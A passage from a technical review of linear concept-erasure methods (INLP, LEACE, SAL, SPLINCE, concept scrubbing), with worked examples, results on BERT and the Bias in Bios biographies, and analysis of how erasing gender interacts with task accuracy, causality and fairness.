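The theorem concerns loss, but attackers' results are usually reported as accuracy, and a linear rule can be accurate even when no linear predictor has a lower loss than a constant guess. Suppose that four women have the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 on the only number in their vectors, and four men all have 0. Both means are zero, so no linear predictor can achieve a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess. But the rule "answer woman above 0.5" is right about seven of the eight people. Ordinary training would not find this rule, because a classifier that gave the number a positive weight would incur a large loss on the woman at −3. Haghighatkhah and colleagues, who judged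 success by the number of misclassified points, had warned that outliers could weaken mean projection in this way. They proposed replacing the means with Tukey medians, a kind of median for points in many dimensions, which come with a guarantee about misclassifications. Tukey medians take a lot of computation for long vectors, so the researchers recommend means in practice.

### Whiten, project, unwhiten

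The theorem also shows which edits work. Let Σ_XZ be the table of covariances between the vectors and the attribute. An edit of the form Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a fixed vector, guarantees linear guardedness exactly when

P Σ_XZ = 0

Mean projection passes this test, and so does SAL if it deletes every direction that varies with the attribute. Many other matrices also pass, including one that turns every vector into zero. Of these edits, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) changes the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance between the original and edited vectors.

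INLP, R-LACE, mean projection and SAL all use orthogonal projections, which move each vector at right angles to the surface on which it lands. That is the shortest route to a given surface, but the condition above doesn't require any particular surface. It only says which directions P must delete. Belrose and colleagues use this freedom to choose where the vectors land. The result is usually an oblique projection, which moves vectors at a slant. Its formula is

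r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − E[X])

The matrices correspond to three operations:

1. **Whiten.** Subtract the mean vector E[X] and multiply by W, which stretches and squeezes the data until all directions have the same variance and no two are correlated.
2. **Project.** Use Q to pick out the part of the whitened vector that varies with the attribute.
3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply by W⁺, which reverses the stretching, and subtract the result from the original vector.

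For an attribute with two values, the formula becomes simpler. Let m be the mean vector, c the covariance direction, and w the regression weights for predicting the attribute. Then

r(x) = x − [w·(x − m) / (w·c)] c

LEACE therefore scores each vector with the regression weights, as INLP would, but moves it along the difference between the group means, as mean projection would. In the example, w = (−1, 1), c = (0, 1), the mean is zero and w·c = 1. The woman's vector (1, 2) has a score of 2 − 1 = 1, so LEACE subtracts (0, 1) and leaves (1, 1). The man's vector (1, 0) has a score of −1, so LEACE adds (0, 1), which also gives (1, 1).

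| | Original | INLP, one round | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Woman | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Man | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Man | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

One round of INLP makes the smallest change, but it doesn't hide gender, and the second round raises the total change to 3. Mean projection and LEACE both hide gender completely. LEACE makes half as large a change because it keeps the part of the second number that depends on the first number, which has nothing to do with gender. Belrose and colleagues use this example to show that an orthogonal projection can be needlessly destructive.

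LEACE requires only averages and covariances, so it needs no adversary, gradient descent or choice of how many rounds to run. Fitting it takes labelled data, but the fitted edit works on people whose gender is unknown. If gender is also known when the edit is applied, a variant called Oracle LEACE can make an even smaller edit by shifting each group's vectors until the groups have the same mean. A hiring system that used this variant would have to record every applicant's gender.

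"Smallest" refers to distance in the vector space, not to the effect on a particular task. LEACE does not take the main task into account, so if gender is correlated with profession, even the smallest edit can remove information about professions. A later variant is designed to prevent this.

### LEACE on the biographies

Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the last-layer CLS vectors of frozen BERT. A new linear classifier did no better than chance at predicting gender from the edited vectors. R-LACE came close to this result with an edit of similar size, but took about a hundred times as long to fit.

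| Profession classifier | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

LEACE cut the gap by more than half and lowered accuracy by two points. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the edited vectors, it regained 0.8 points of accuracy, but about two thirds of the reduction in the gap disappeared.

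The refitted classifier learned to use the remaining information differently. It received the same edited vectors as before, so refitting did not make gender linearly readable again. As with INLP, gender can be hidden across the whole dataset but still readable within one profession, and a refitted classifier may use it there. The figure of 0.084 therefore describes LEACE with one particular classifier. Anyone who trains a new classifier on the edited vectors, as Ravfogel and colleagues recommended for INLP, needs to measure the gap again.

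### Which layer uses part of speech?

A smaller edit should also show more clearly what a model relies on. Belrose and colleagues repeated the amnesic probing experiment on BERT-base, erasing 18 part-of-speech labels from one layer at a time.

LEACE deleted 17 dimensions, because the means of 18 groups can differ from the overall mean in at most 17 independent directions. INLP deleted 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, but a new classifier could still predict part of speech better than by guessing the most common label.

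The two methods gave different results for where the information matters. With LEACE, erasure had only mild effects up to layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11. With INLP, the largest effect was at layer 6. The LEACE result is more credible, because INLP deleted almost half of a layer's 768 dimensions, which can damage word prediction for many reasons. Elazar and colleagues had found the largest effect at layer 11 in their original INLP experiment, so INLP's results also varied between set-ups. Probes predicted part of speech best from earlier layers.

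Researchers still use LEACE to compare BERT's layers. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) used it to erase three concepts from BERT-base, one layer at a time. The concepts were whether a text contains a negation, whether its sentiment is positive, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each concept, Billa took pairs of minimally different inputs and measured the fraction by which the erasure reduced the distance between their vectors.

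| Concept | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.068 | 0.099 |
| Sentiment | 0.026 | 0.032 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| Entailment | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.039 | 0.031 |

Random edits of matching strength changed the distances by less than 0.01, so the effects are small but specific to the erased directions. Erasing each of the three concepts had a larger effect in later layers than in early ones. But even at layer 11, erasing negation removed only about a tenth of the distance between the paired inputs, so most of the difference between them lay outside the erased directions.

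Distances between vectors do not measure changes in a model's decisions, so Billa also tested the erasures on five tasks. The erasures passed 8 of 11 checks that they affected the intended concept and little else. One check failed because BERT solved the task so easily, with 96.3% accuracy, that the test could not detect any harm. In another failed check, erasing negation lowered accuracy from 59% to 45.7% at layer 6 but improved performance on average over the deeper layers. Billa treats the experiment as supporting evidence rather than a main result.

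### Scrubbing every layer

A concept erased from one layer can return in later layers. A probe had already recovered part of speech from BERT's later layers after an erasure with INLP, and LEACE has the same limitation. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports an example in which LEACE erased a measure of an object's spatial extent from the output of the model's first block. A linear probe could then explain none of the variation in that measure. After the attention step of the next block, a new probe explained 90.9% of it, compared with 91.2% in the unedited model. The network had recomputed the measure from information that LEACE left in place.

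Belrose and colleagues therefore developed *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer. It would not be enough to fit all the edits to the original model and switch them on together, because each edit changes the vectors that reach the later layers. Concept scrubbing works through the layers in order:

1. Compute the vectors at the current layer.
2. Fit LEACE to these vectors and edit them.
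3. Pass the edited vectors to the next layer and repeat.

INLP is unsuitable for use at every layer of a language model, since deleting so many directions each time would reduce the output to gibberish. LEACE uses an oblique projection, which can lengthen vectors, and in early experiments the vectors at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed. SAL's projection is orthogonal, so it cannot lengthen a vector. Belrose and colleagues therefore blend LEACE's matrix with SAL's whenever LEACE alone would increase the total variance, so that the variance matches the original. The blend still hides the concept because any mixture of two matrices that satisfy PΣ_XZ = 0 also satisfies it.

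They scrubbed part of speech from seven LLaMA and Pythia language models, which write text one word piece at a time. The table gives the average number of bits four of these models need to encode each byte of text. Higher numbers mean worse predictions.

| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Word-piece frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
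| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part of speech did a great deal of harm, while random deletion did almost none. The amount of harm depended heavily on the scrubbing method. In LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the loss by 1.04 bits and SAL by 2.55. Both methods remove all linearly readable part-of-speech information from each layer, so Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference to SAL doing more damage to other information. A researcher who had used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on part of speech.

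The LEACE figures may be too high as well. The last column gives the score for predicting each word piece from its overall frequency alone. After scrubbing with LEACE, both LLaMA models in the table still did better than this, but both Pythia models did worse. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use other clues from the context, or at least the frequencies. Scrubbing must therefore have disrupted something else in the Pythia models, perhaps because their layers had to process vectors unlike any from training. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts than part of speech, and checks on whether a scrubbed model's behaviour changes in the expected way.

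## 2022 to 2025: why erasing a correlated attribute also changes the main task

Most of the surgeons in Bias in Bios are men, so a biography that mentions operations is probably a man's. The same words help a classifier recognise surgeons. An edit that hides gender from linear classifiers therefore has to alter information that the main task needs. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argued that the usual removal methods can harm performance on the main task, and can even make a classifier depend on gender when it did not before.

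### Features that come from the concept

Kumar and colleagues use causal terms to define what a method should remove. A feature is one of the numbers in a vector. It is *concept-causal* if it changes when someone changes the concept and alters the text to match. For example, a feature that changes when "she" replaces "he" is concept-causal for gender. For simplicity, they treat all other features as main-task features. An ideal edit removes the concept-causal features and leaves the main-task features intact. In practice, they would tolerate some leftover concept-causal features, but not the loss of main-task features that are correlated with the concept.

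This goal differs from linear guardedness. If most nurses are women, a number that encodes only profession also predicts gender. Kumar and colleagues would leave that number unchanged, but linear guardedness requires changing it.

### Why a gender probe uses profession

INLP and adversarial training both rely on a probe to find the concept. Kumar and colleagues asked whether a probe would pick out the right features under ideal conditions. They assumed that different numbers in the representation encode gender and profession, and that the gender numbers alone distinguish women from men perfectly. Using the profession numbers as well could not then make the probe more accurate.

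A maximum-margin probe for gender, such as an SVM, provably uses profession as well if profession also separates the women from the men among the people closest to the boundary. Logistic regression, trained long enough on separable data, ends up with the same classifier under mild conditions.

An example with six people shows this. In the vectors below, the first number encodes profession (positive for nurses, negative for surgeons) and the second encodes gender (positive for women).

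| Person | Original vector | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurse | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) |
| Female surgeon | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −3) | (1, −1) |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A probe with weights (0, 1) uses only gender and classifies everyone correctly. The people closest to its boundary are the female nurse at (1, 1) and the male surgeon at (−1, −1), each at a distance of 1. Changing the weights to (0.71, 0.71) increases their distance to 1.41 and reduces the female surgeon's from 3 to 1.41. The smallest distance is now 1.41, the widest margin possible here, so an SVM gives profession as much weight as gender.

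The general proof also tilts the probe slightly towards profession. For the people closest to the boundary, gender's contribution shrinks only with the square of the tilt, while profession's grows in proportion to the tilt, so a small enough tilt always widens the margin. Kumar and colleagues likewise proved that a maximum-margin classifier for the main task, profession, may use gender even if the profession features would suffice.

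### What this does to INLP and adversarial training

INLP deletes the direction that the probe finds, and the table's last column shows the results. Suppose a profession classifier uses only the first number, so it did not use gender before the edit. The female nurse at (1, 3) and the male nurse at (1, −3) both scored 1. After the edit, she scores −1 and he scores 2. Every woman's score is now at most zero, and every man's is at least zero. Deleting the direction (0, 1) instead would not have changed any profession score.

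Kumar and colleagues call this *mixing* and prove that later rounds of INLP cannot undo it. In an extreme case where the probe uses only main-task features, the first round damages those features and leaves the concept intact. Enough further rounds may remove all the information in the vectors.

For adversarial training, they analysed a simple network in which the task classifier and the adversary both read a single number. Let y be +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, and z be +1 for women and −1 for men. One encoder outputs y, which carries no information about gender beyond what profession gives. Another outputs y + 0.3z, which is 1.3 for female nurses, 0.7 for male nurses, −0.7 for female surgeons and −1.3 for male surgeons. The two outputs have the same sign for every person. An adversary that guesses gender from the sign is therefore equally accurate with either encoder, even though the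 second still uses gender.

Training may even favour an encoder that uses gender. If gender agrees with profession among the people closest to the profession boundary, mixing in some gender widens the task classifier's margin. Under further assumptions, it also improves the combined objective of doing the task and defeating the adversary. However, the proof fixes the adversary's threshold at zero. With a threshold of 1, an adversary could separate the female nurses from the male ones in the example. Real adversaries can move their threshold, so experiments are needed to show whether the problem arises in practice.

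### Tests on classifiers that ignored the concept

Kumar and colleagues tested removal on *clean* classifiers, which they had trained not to use the concept. All the training examples had the same value of the concept, so it could not help with the task.

| Data | Main task | Concept | Data for the clean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words, such as "never" | Pairs without negation words |
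| Tweets | Whether the tweet mentions another user | Author's gender | Tweets by women |
| Tweets | Positive or negative sentiment | Author's race | Tweets labelled as by white authors |
| Synthetic text | Whether a sentence contains a number word, such as "fifteen" | Sentence length | Sentences of one length |

Both sets of tweets come from the data that Elazar and Goldberg used. For the real texts, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa and repeated the experiments with BERT. They then froze each classifier and ran INLP on data in which the concept and the main-task label agreed in a chosen fraction κ of cases. The two are uncorrelated at κ = 0.5 and always agree at κ = 1. Since the classifiers did not use the concept, a good removal method should not have changed their predictions.

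INLP instead made most of them much less accurate. On the synthetic text, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the same as random guessing, and it fell faster when κ was higher. On MultiNLI, it fell to chance for every κ above 0.5. On both sets of tweets, it fell below 60% whenever there was a correlation. BERT gave similar results.

The probes' accuracy helps explain the collapse. When negation was not correlated with the main-task label in MultiNLI, a new probe could not predict it from the clean classifier's vectors. The probe's accuracy rose with κ once the two were correlated, although the vectors still contained no features that came from negation. The probe was using features of the main task, so INLP deleted them. The vectors did not shrink to zero, probably because RoBERTa also encodes information unrelated to either label.

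Freezing the last layer makes this a harsh test, since Ravfogel and colleagues recommend retraining it after INLP. Kumar and colleagues therefore also retrained the layer after every round. Accuracy then fell less, but still by more than 20% for κ above 0.8 on MultiNLI, the sentiment tweets and the synthetic text.

A user could avoid the collapse by stopping INLP as soon as accuracy starts to fall. Kumar and colleagues tested how this affects the classifier using synthetic text, in which they could change a sentence's length without changing anything else that mattered. With κ = 0.8, accuracy first fell after a few rounds. At that point, changing the length moved the classifier's probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP. With a retrained last layer, the change was about 10 points. Stopping early saved accuracy but left a classifier that relied more on the concept than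 the original did.

These results also mean that amnesic probing can give false positives. The clean classifiers did not use the concept, yet erasing it reduced their accuracy, which would count as evidence of use under amnesic probing. Elazar and colleagues' control with random directions would not catch this error, because random deletions rarely hit the main-task features so precisely. Their other control, which gives the concept's label back after erasure, could catch it. With κ = 0.8, the label alone would allow only 80% accuracy, so accuracy would not fully recover if INLP had removed everything else useful to the task.

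### A score for reliance on the concept

Real texts rarely allow an experimenter to change only the concept. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed a *spuriousness score*, which looks at the people who go against the correlation, such as male nurses and female surgeons. A classifier that uses gender as a shortcut should do badly on this minority. For a classifier f, the score is

ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f(minority) / Acc*(minority)|

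where Acc* is the accuracy of a clean classifier. If the clean classifier is right about 80% of the minority and f about 60%, the score is |1 − 0.6/0.8| = 0.25. On two versions of the synthetic text, the score had correlations of 0.83 and 0.95 with the measured effect of changing the length.

The score cannot distinguish reliance on a concept from general damage. A classifier that guesses at random uses no concept, but it would classify about 50% of the minority group correctly and score 0.375. The score is most informative when overall accuracy has hardly changed.

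By this measure, adversarial training reduced reliance on negation in MultiNLI but left it well above zero. On the tweets, it produced no significant reduction, even though Kumar and colleagues tried a range of adversary strengths and kept the best. After adversarial training on MultiNLI, a probe's accuracy stopped falling at about κ. It would also stop there after a perfect removal, because the main-task features would still predict the concept, so a probe's accuracy cannot show whether a removal was perfect or partial.

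Adversarial training also made clean classifiers rely on the concept, both on MultiNLI and on synthetic text with 30% of its labels flipped at random. On synthetic text without flipped labels, the score stayed at zero. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced this reliance.

### Four kinds of person

Kumar and colleagues expect any method based on probes to fail in similar ways. LEACE trains no probe and makes the smallest edit that guarantees linear guardedness, but erasing an attribute correlated with the main task still affects that task.

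Suppose again that y is +1 for nurses and −1 for surgeons, z is +1 for women and −1 for men, and each person's vector is simply (y, z). Half the people are women and half are nurses. Profession and gender agree for 80% of people, which makes their correlation 0.6. The women's average vector is (0.6, 1) and the men's is (−0.6, −1), so the covariance direction is c = (0.6, 1). The second number is gender itself, so the regression weights for predicting gender are w = (0, 1), and w·c = 1. LEACE gives

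(y, z) − z × (0.6, 1) = (y − 0.6z, 0)

Now take a profession classifier whose score is the first number. Before the edit, its score was y, and gender made no difference.

| Person | Share | Score before | Score after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 40% | 1 | 0.4 |
| Male nurse | 10% | 1 | 1.6 |
| Female surgeon | 10% | −1 | −1.6 |
| Male surgeon | 40% | −1 | −0.4 |

The average score after the LEACE edit is the same for both genders. For women it is 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0, and for men 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. But the edit has given gender a direct effect on the score, which it did not have before. Changing z from −1 to +1 while keeping y fixed now lowers the score by 1.2.

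The new score measures how unusual a person's profession is for their gender. A male nurse is more unusual than a female nurse, so his score is higher. A recruiter who ranked candidates for a nursing job by this score would put every male nurse above every female nurse. The classifier would still get everyone's profession right with a cut-off at zero, but with a cut-off at 0.5 it would recognise all the male nurses and none of the female ones.

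No other linear edit avoids this, because linear guardedness requires deleting the direction (0.6, 1). The only linear combinations of y and z left are multiples of y − 0.6z. Mean projection, for instance, leaves about 0.74 × (y − 0.6z) in the first number. A classifier retrained on the edited vectors can rescale this quantity but can't separate y from z.

Deleting only the second number would leave (y, 0). The profession score would stay at y, with no direct effect of gender. But a linear classifier could still guess gender from profession with 80% accuracy, so gender would not be linearly guarded. More generally, Simai and colleagues state that if the information to be kept is statistically entangled with the concept, no method can preserve all of that information and also erase the concept perfectly.

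Even after LEACE, the rule "answer woman if the score is above zero" is still 80% accurate, because LEACE's guarantee applies to loss, not accuracy. The four scores also all differ, so a non-linear classifier could identify everyone's gender.

### Which effect disappears depends on the causes

The direct effect of gender may be only part of its total effect. Whether LEACE removes the total effect depends on why gender and profession are correlated.

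Suppose first that gender influences which career people enter, and that nothing else links the two. If an intervention made everyone a woman, 80% would become nurses, and the average of y would be 0.6. If it made everyone a man, the average would be −0.6. The average total effect of gender on the score after LEACE is then

(0.6 − 0.6) − (−0.6 + 0.6) = 0

The direct effect of −1.2 cancels the +1.2 effect through profession, so the total effect is zero. Without confounding, the total effect is also zero for any linear score on vectors edited with LEACE. This is because the edit gives both groups the same average vector, and the average under an intervention equals the average in the corresponding group when there is no confounding.

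Now suppose that gender does not influence profession. The correlation could come from selection, if websites are more likely to publish biographies of female nurses and male surgeons than of other people. With another attribute, such as race, a common cause is also possible: family history may influence both a person's race and their career. In either case, changing z leaves everyone's profession as it was. The average of y is 0 whichever value z takes, and the total effect is

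(0 − 0.6) − (0 + 0.6) = −1.2

| Edit | Direct effect | Total effect if gender influences profession | Total effect with selection or a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or delete z only | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| LEACE | −1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |

LEACE thus removes the average total effect in one case and creates an effect in the other. Researchers cannot tell from the vectors which case applies, because all the causal graphs produce the same four groups in the same proportions. To claim a causal result, they need outside knowledge of how the correlation arose.

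Even where the average total effect is zero, individual scores can change. Suppose becoming a woman never makes anyone less likely to be a nurse. For the average of y to rise from −0.6 to 0.6, 60% of people must switch from surgeon to nurse, and their scores rise by 0.8. The other 40% keep their profession, and their scores fall by 1.2. The average change is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0, but everyone's score changes, so the predictor would not be counterfactually fair.

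Kumar and colleagues' definition of a concept-causal feature also depends on the causal graph. If gender influences careers, changing gender changes the number that represents profession, so that number is concept-causal and removing it would be part of the goal. Their diagrams show profession as a main-task feature that should survive removal, which assumes that gender does not influence profession.

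### Smaller edits

Ravfogel accepts that INLP and R-LACE rely on correlation and that one can construct cases where they find the wrong directions, but considers them effective in practice. That assessment doesn't help a user tell whether a particular edit has gone wrong.

Smaller edits, such as LEACE and mean projection, avoid many of the random changes that led Dobrzeniecka and colleagues to replace INLP in amnesic probing. But they still alter the profession score in the four-person example, because deleting one direction is enough to change it.

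Another option is to consider the main task when choosing what to delete. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) describes existing methods as "overzealous" because they also remove desirable features, and proposes estimating the directions for the concept and the main task together. Such methods keep more information about the task but give up linear guardedness, much as deleting only z does in the example.

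### SPLINCE: keeping the covariance with the task

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to keep both. Their method, SPLINCE, adds a second condition to the one behind LEACE. With Σ_XZ for the covariances between the vectors and the attribute, and Σ_XY for those between the vectors and the main-task label, the matrix P must satisfy

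P Σ_XZ = 0 and P Σ_XY = Σ_XY

The first condition hides the attribute from linear classifiers. The second requires every number in the vector to keep its covariance with the task label. Among all matrices that meet both conditions, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the vectors least. For vectors with a mean of zero, it is

P = W⁺ V (UᵀV)⁻¹ Uᵀ W

As in LEACE, W whitens the vectors and W⁺ reverses the whitening. The columns of U are the directions in the whitened space that do not vary with the attribute, so UᵀW keeps only the components along them. The columns of V span the space that will contain the edited vectors, which includes the directions that vary with the task. V(UᵀV)⁻¹ gives the point in that space with the same components along U. If the attribute's directions and the task's directions are at right angles after whitening, V equals U and the formula reduces to LEACE.

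SPLINCE can't work if the two sets of directions overlap after whitening. For example, if gender and profession varied with the vectors along exactly the same direction, no matrix could both delete and preserve that direction.

In the four-person example, Σ_XZ is (0.6, 1) and Σ_XY is (1, 0.6). The two conditions alone determine P. To delete (0.6, 1), the output must be some fixed vector times y − 0.6z. To preserve the covariance with profession, that vector must be (1, 0.6) divided by 0.64, because y − 0.6z has a covariance of 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64 with y. SPLINCE therefore gives

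(1.5625, 0.9375) × (y − 0.6z)

LEACE had reduced the first number's covariance with profession from 1 to 0.64, and SPLINCE restores it to 1 by scaling up what LEACE left. The four scores become 0.625 for female nurses, 2.5 for male nurses, −2.5 for female surgeons and −0.625 for male surgeons. Changing only gender now moves the score by 1.875, compared with 1.2 after LEACE. Because SPLINCE only changed the scale, gender has the same influence relative to profession as it did after LEACE. Preserving covariance with the task therefore does not prevent gender from directly affecting the score.

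Holstege and colleagues also proved that SPLINCE often makes no difference to the final predictions. If two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier retrained on either set of edited vectors gives the same predictions, provided that the loss has a single minimum and training does not penalise large weights. This is because the two sets of vectors differ only by a reversible linear map, which the classifier's new weights can compensate for. LEACE, SAL and SPLINCE delete the same directions, so they are equivalent under these conditions. In the example, all three leave multiples of y − 0.6z, and retraining rescales them. SPLINCE can help only if training penalises large weights or if the last layer stays fixed, as is usual with large language models.

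Holstege and colleagues mainly tested the first case by using a fine-tuned BERT to distinguish professors from everyone else in biographies from Bias in Bios. They varied how strongly being a professor correlated with being male in the training sets, and used a test set with no such correlation. After editing the CLS vectors, they retrained the last layer with a penalty on large weights. They measured overall accuracy and accuracy on the worst-performing of the four combinations of gender and profession. In a second test, the task was to detect toxic comments, and the concept to hide was the comment's language (English, German or French).

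They expected SPLINCE's advantage to grow with the correlation, because the directions of strongly correlated labels tend to be more alike, so erasing one removes more of the other. They report that SPLINCE outperformed the other projections on the biographies and damaged the main task less. For the second case, they edited language models without retraining them. They report that SPLINCE did better on WinoBias, a test of gender stereotypes about occupations, and that it removed stereotypes while keeping factual information correlated with them. The biography test measures the classifier's accuracy for each group, but not whether its answer for one person would change with that person's gender.

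*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives the conditions for LEACE and SPLINCE from a more general framework. It notes that SPLINCE preserves both the overall size and the direction of the covariance with the task, and that preserving only the size would be a weaker requirement.

### Pairs of texts

Kumar and colleagues recommend checking whether a removal method turns a classifier that does not use the concept into one that does. LEACE and SPLINCE both fail this check in the four-person example if gender does not influence profession.

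As an alternative, they suggest paired counterfactual texts. For each training text, a second version is written by a person or generated by rules, changing the concept but keeping the rest of the meaning. Training then pushes the classifier to represent both versions the same way. In the example, the vectors of each pair are (y, 1) and (y, −1). Their difference, (0, 2), contains only gender, whereas the difference between the average woman and the average man, (1.2, 2), also contains profession. Training on the pairs would teach the classifier to ignore z and keep y.

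The result has the same limits as deleting z. Gender can still be guessed from profession with 80% accuracy, and if gender influences careers, the total effect of 1.2 remains. The pairs must also cover every way a text can signal the concept. If they swap only pronouns, a classifier can still use words like "husband".

Kumar and colleagues also suggest leaving the vectors unchanged and imposing fairness requirements directly on the classifier's predictions. They consider this task better defined, and more relevant if the aim is fair decisions.

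## 2021 to 2025: whether a hidden attribute makes decisions fair

If hiding gender in the vectors made decisions fair, fairness requirements on predictions would be unnecessary. Linear guardedness does constrain predictions. *LEACE* proves that vectors linearly guard gender exactly when every linear predictor gives women and men the same average score.

Equal average scores do not ensure equal decisions. In the four-person example, both genders had an average score of zero after LEACE. Yet a classifier that predicts "nurse" for every score above zero does so for 80% of the women and 20% of the men.

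The guarantee also depends on who is in the data. Suppose the same edit is later applied to a group in which half the women and half the men are nurses. The average score is now −0.6 for women and 0.6 for men. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves more generally that no representation can guarantee equal rates of positive decisions for every classifier built on it and every population.

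### Guardedness as missing information

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, asked how much a classifier's answers can reveal about an attribute that an edit has hidden from linear classifiers. They measure this by how much the vectors improve the best available guess. For a family of classifiers V, vectors X and an attribute Z, the predictive information is

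I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

H_V(Z) is the lowest cross-entropy that a classifier in V can reach without the vectors, and H_V(Z | X) is the lowest it can reach with them. With equal numbers of women and men, the best classifier without the vectors gives each gender a probability of 50%, so its cross-entropy is 1 bit per person. If the best classifier with the vectors always gives the correct gender a probability of 80%, its cross-entropy is 0.32 bits, so the vectors provide 0.68 bits of information about gender.

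An edit guards the vectors to within ε if this quantity is below ε. In *log-linear guardedness*, V contains the log-linear classifiers, which turn linear scores into probabilities.

Even if vectors contain no predictive information about gender, outputs computed from them can contain some. The vectors may still contain gender in a form that V cannot extract, and a later classifier may convert it into a form that V can. In standard information theory, by contrast, if vectors contain no information about gender, nothing computed from them can contain any.

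### Two classes

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this conversion cannot happen when the main task has only two answers. Suppose a linear classifier answers "nurse" or "surgeon", and someone guesses gender from the answer alone. The guess depends only on which side of a straight boundary the vector lies, so another linear classifier could make the same guess directly from the vector. If no linear classifier can predict gender well, neither can someone who sees only the answer.

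The proof assumes that the attribute has two values, that no vector lies exactly on the boundary, and that V contains only classifiers that output one of two fixed probabilities, δ on one side of their boundary and 1 − δ on the other. Under the last assumption, the edit must prevent every rule based on a cut-off from predicting the attribute, which LEACE does not guarantee. The theorem therefore does not apply to the four-person example, where the answer "nurse" reveals something about gender.

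A second result uses accuracy instead of cross-entropy. Suppose there are equally many women and men, and no linear classifier can predict gender with an accuracy above 50% + ε. If a two-way classifier says "nurse" for a share p of the women and q of the men, guessing "woman" whenever it says "nurse" is right with probability

½p + ½(1 − q) = ½ + ½(p − q)

This cannot exceed ½ + ε, so p − q is at most 2ε. With ε = 0.02, the two rates differ by at most 4 percentage points. The bound holds even if most nurses are women, as long as the whole dataset is balanced.

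### Four classes

With more than two answers, the protection can disappear completely. Suppose two women have the vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two men have (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the vectors linearly guard gender. A classifier then chooses among four professions, using the weights shown at the top of each column.

| Person | Vector | Nurse (1, 1) | Surgeon (−1, 1) | Teacher (−1, −1) | Lawyer (1, −1) | Answer |
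|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | Nurse |
| Woman | (−1, −1) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | Teacher |
| Man | (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | Surgeon |
| Man | (1, −1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | Lawyer |

Each profession's score averages zero for both women and men, as guardedness requires. But only women get the answers "nurse" and "teacher", and only men get the other two, so the answer reveals the person's gender. This happens because picking the highest score is not a linear operation. A single straight boundary could sort at most three of these four people correctly by gender.

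Ravfogel and colleagues extend the construction to any number of regions. If straight boundaries divide the space into K regions and each region contains people of only one gender, the predictions of some K-class classifier reveal almost the full bit of gender information. This result corrects an argument used to support both INLP and amnesic probing, that a linear last layer cannot recover information that linear classifiers cannot detect.

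The next experiment used frozen BERT vectors of the biographies in Bias in Bios, with gender hidden by R-LACE. The two-way classification tests used 15 random pairs of professions. Classifiers trained to predict the profession revealed little about gender. Classifiers trained to reveal gender did so more successfully, but their predictions still contained less gender information than the unedited vectors. When these classifiers could use more labels, four to eight were enough to recover gender almost perfectly.

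Those labels were whatever grouping best revealed gender, whether or not it matched professions. The experiment shows that a classifier with several classes can leak the attribute, but it does not measure how much an ordinary classifier of 28 professions leaks.

### Equal rates and equal opportunity

Even a classifier whose answers reveal nothing about gender may treat women and men in the same profession differently. *Statistical parity*, also called demographic parity or independence, requires each answer to be equally common in both groups:

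P(Ŷ = y | woman) = P(Ŷ = y | man)

*Equal opportunity* requires a TPR gap of zero.

The two conditions conflict when women and men enter a profession at different rates. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men are nurses, and the classifier labels 40 people in each group as nurses.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| True nurses | 60 | 20 |
| People called nurses | 40 | 40 |
| True nurses among them | 40 | 20 |
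| Share called nurses | 40% | 40% |
| True positive rate | 67% | 100% |

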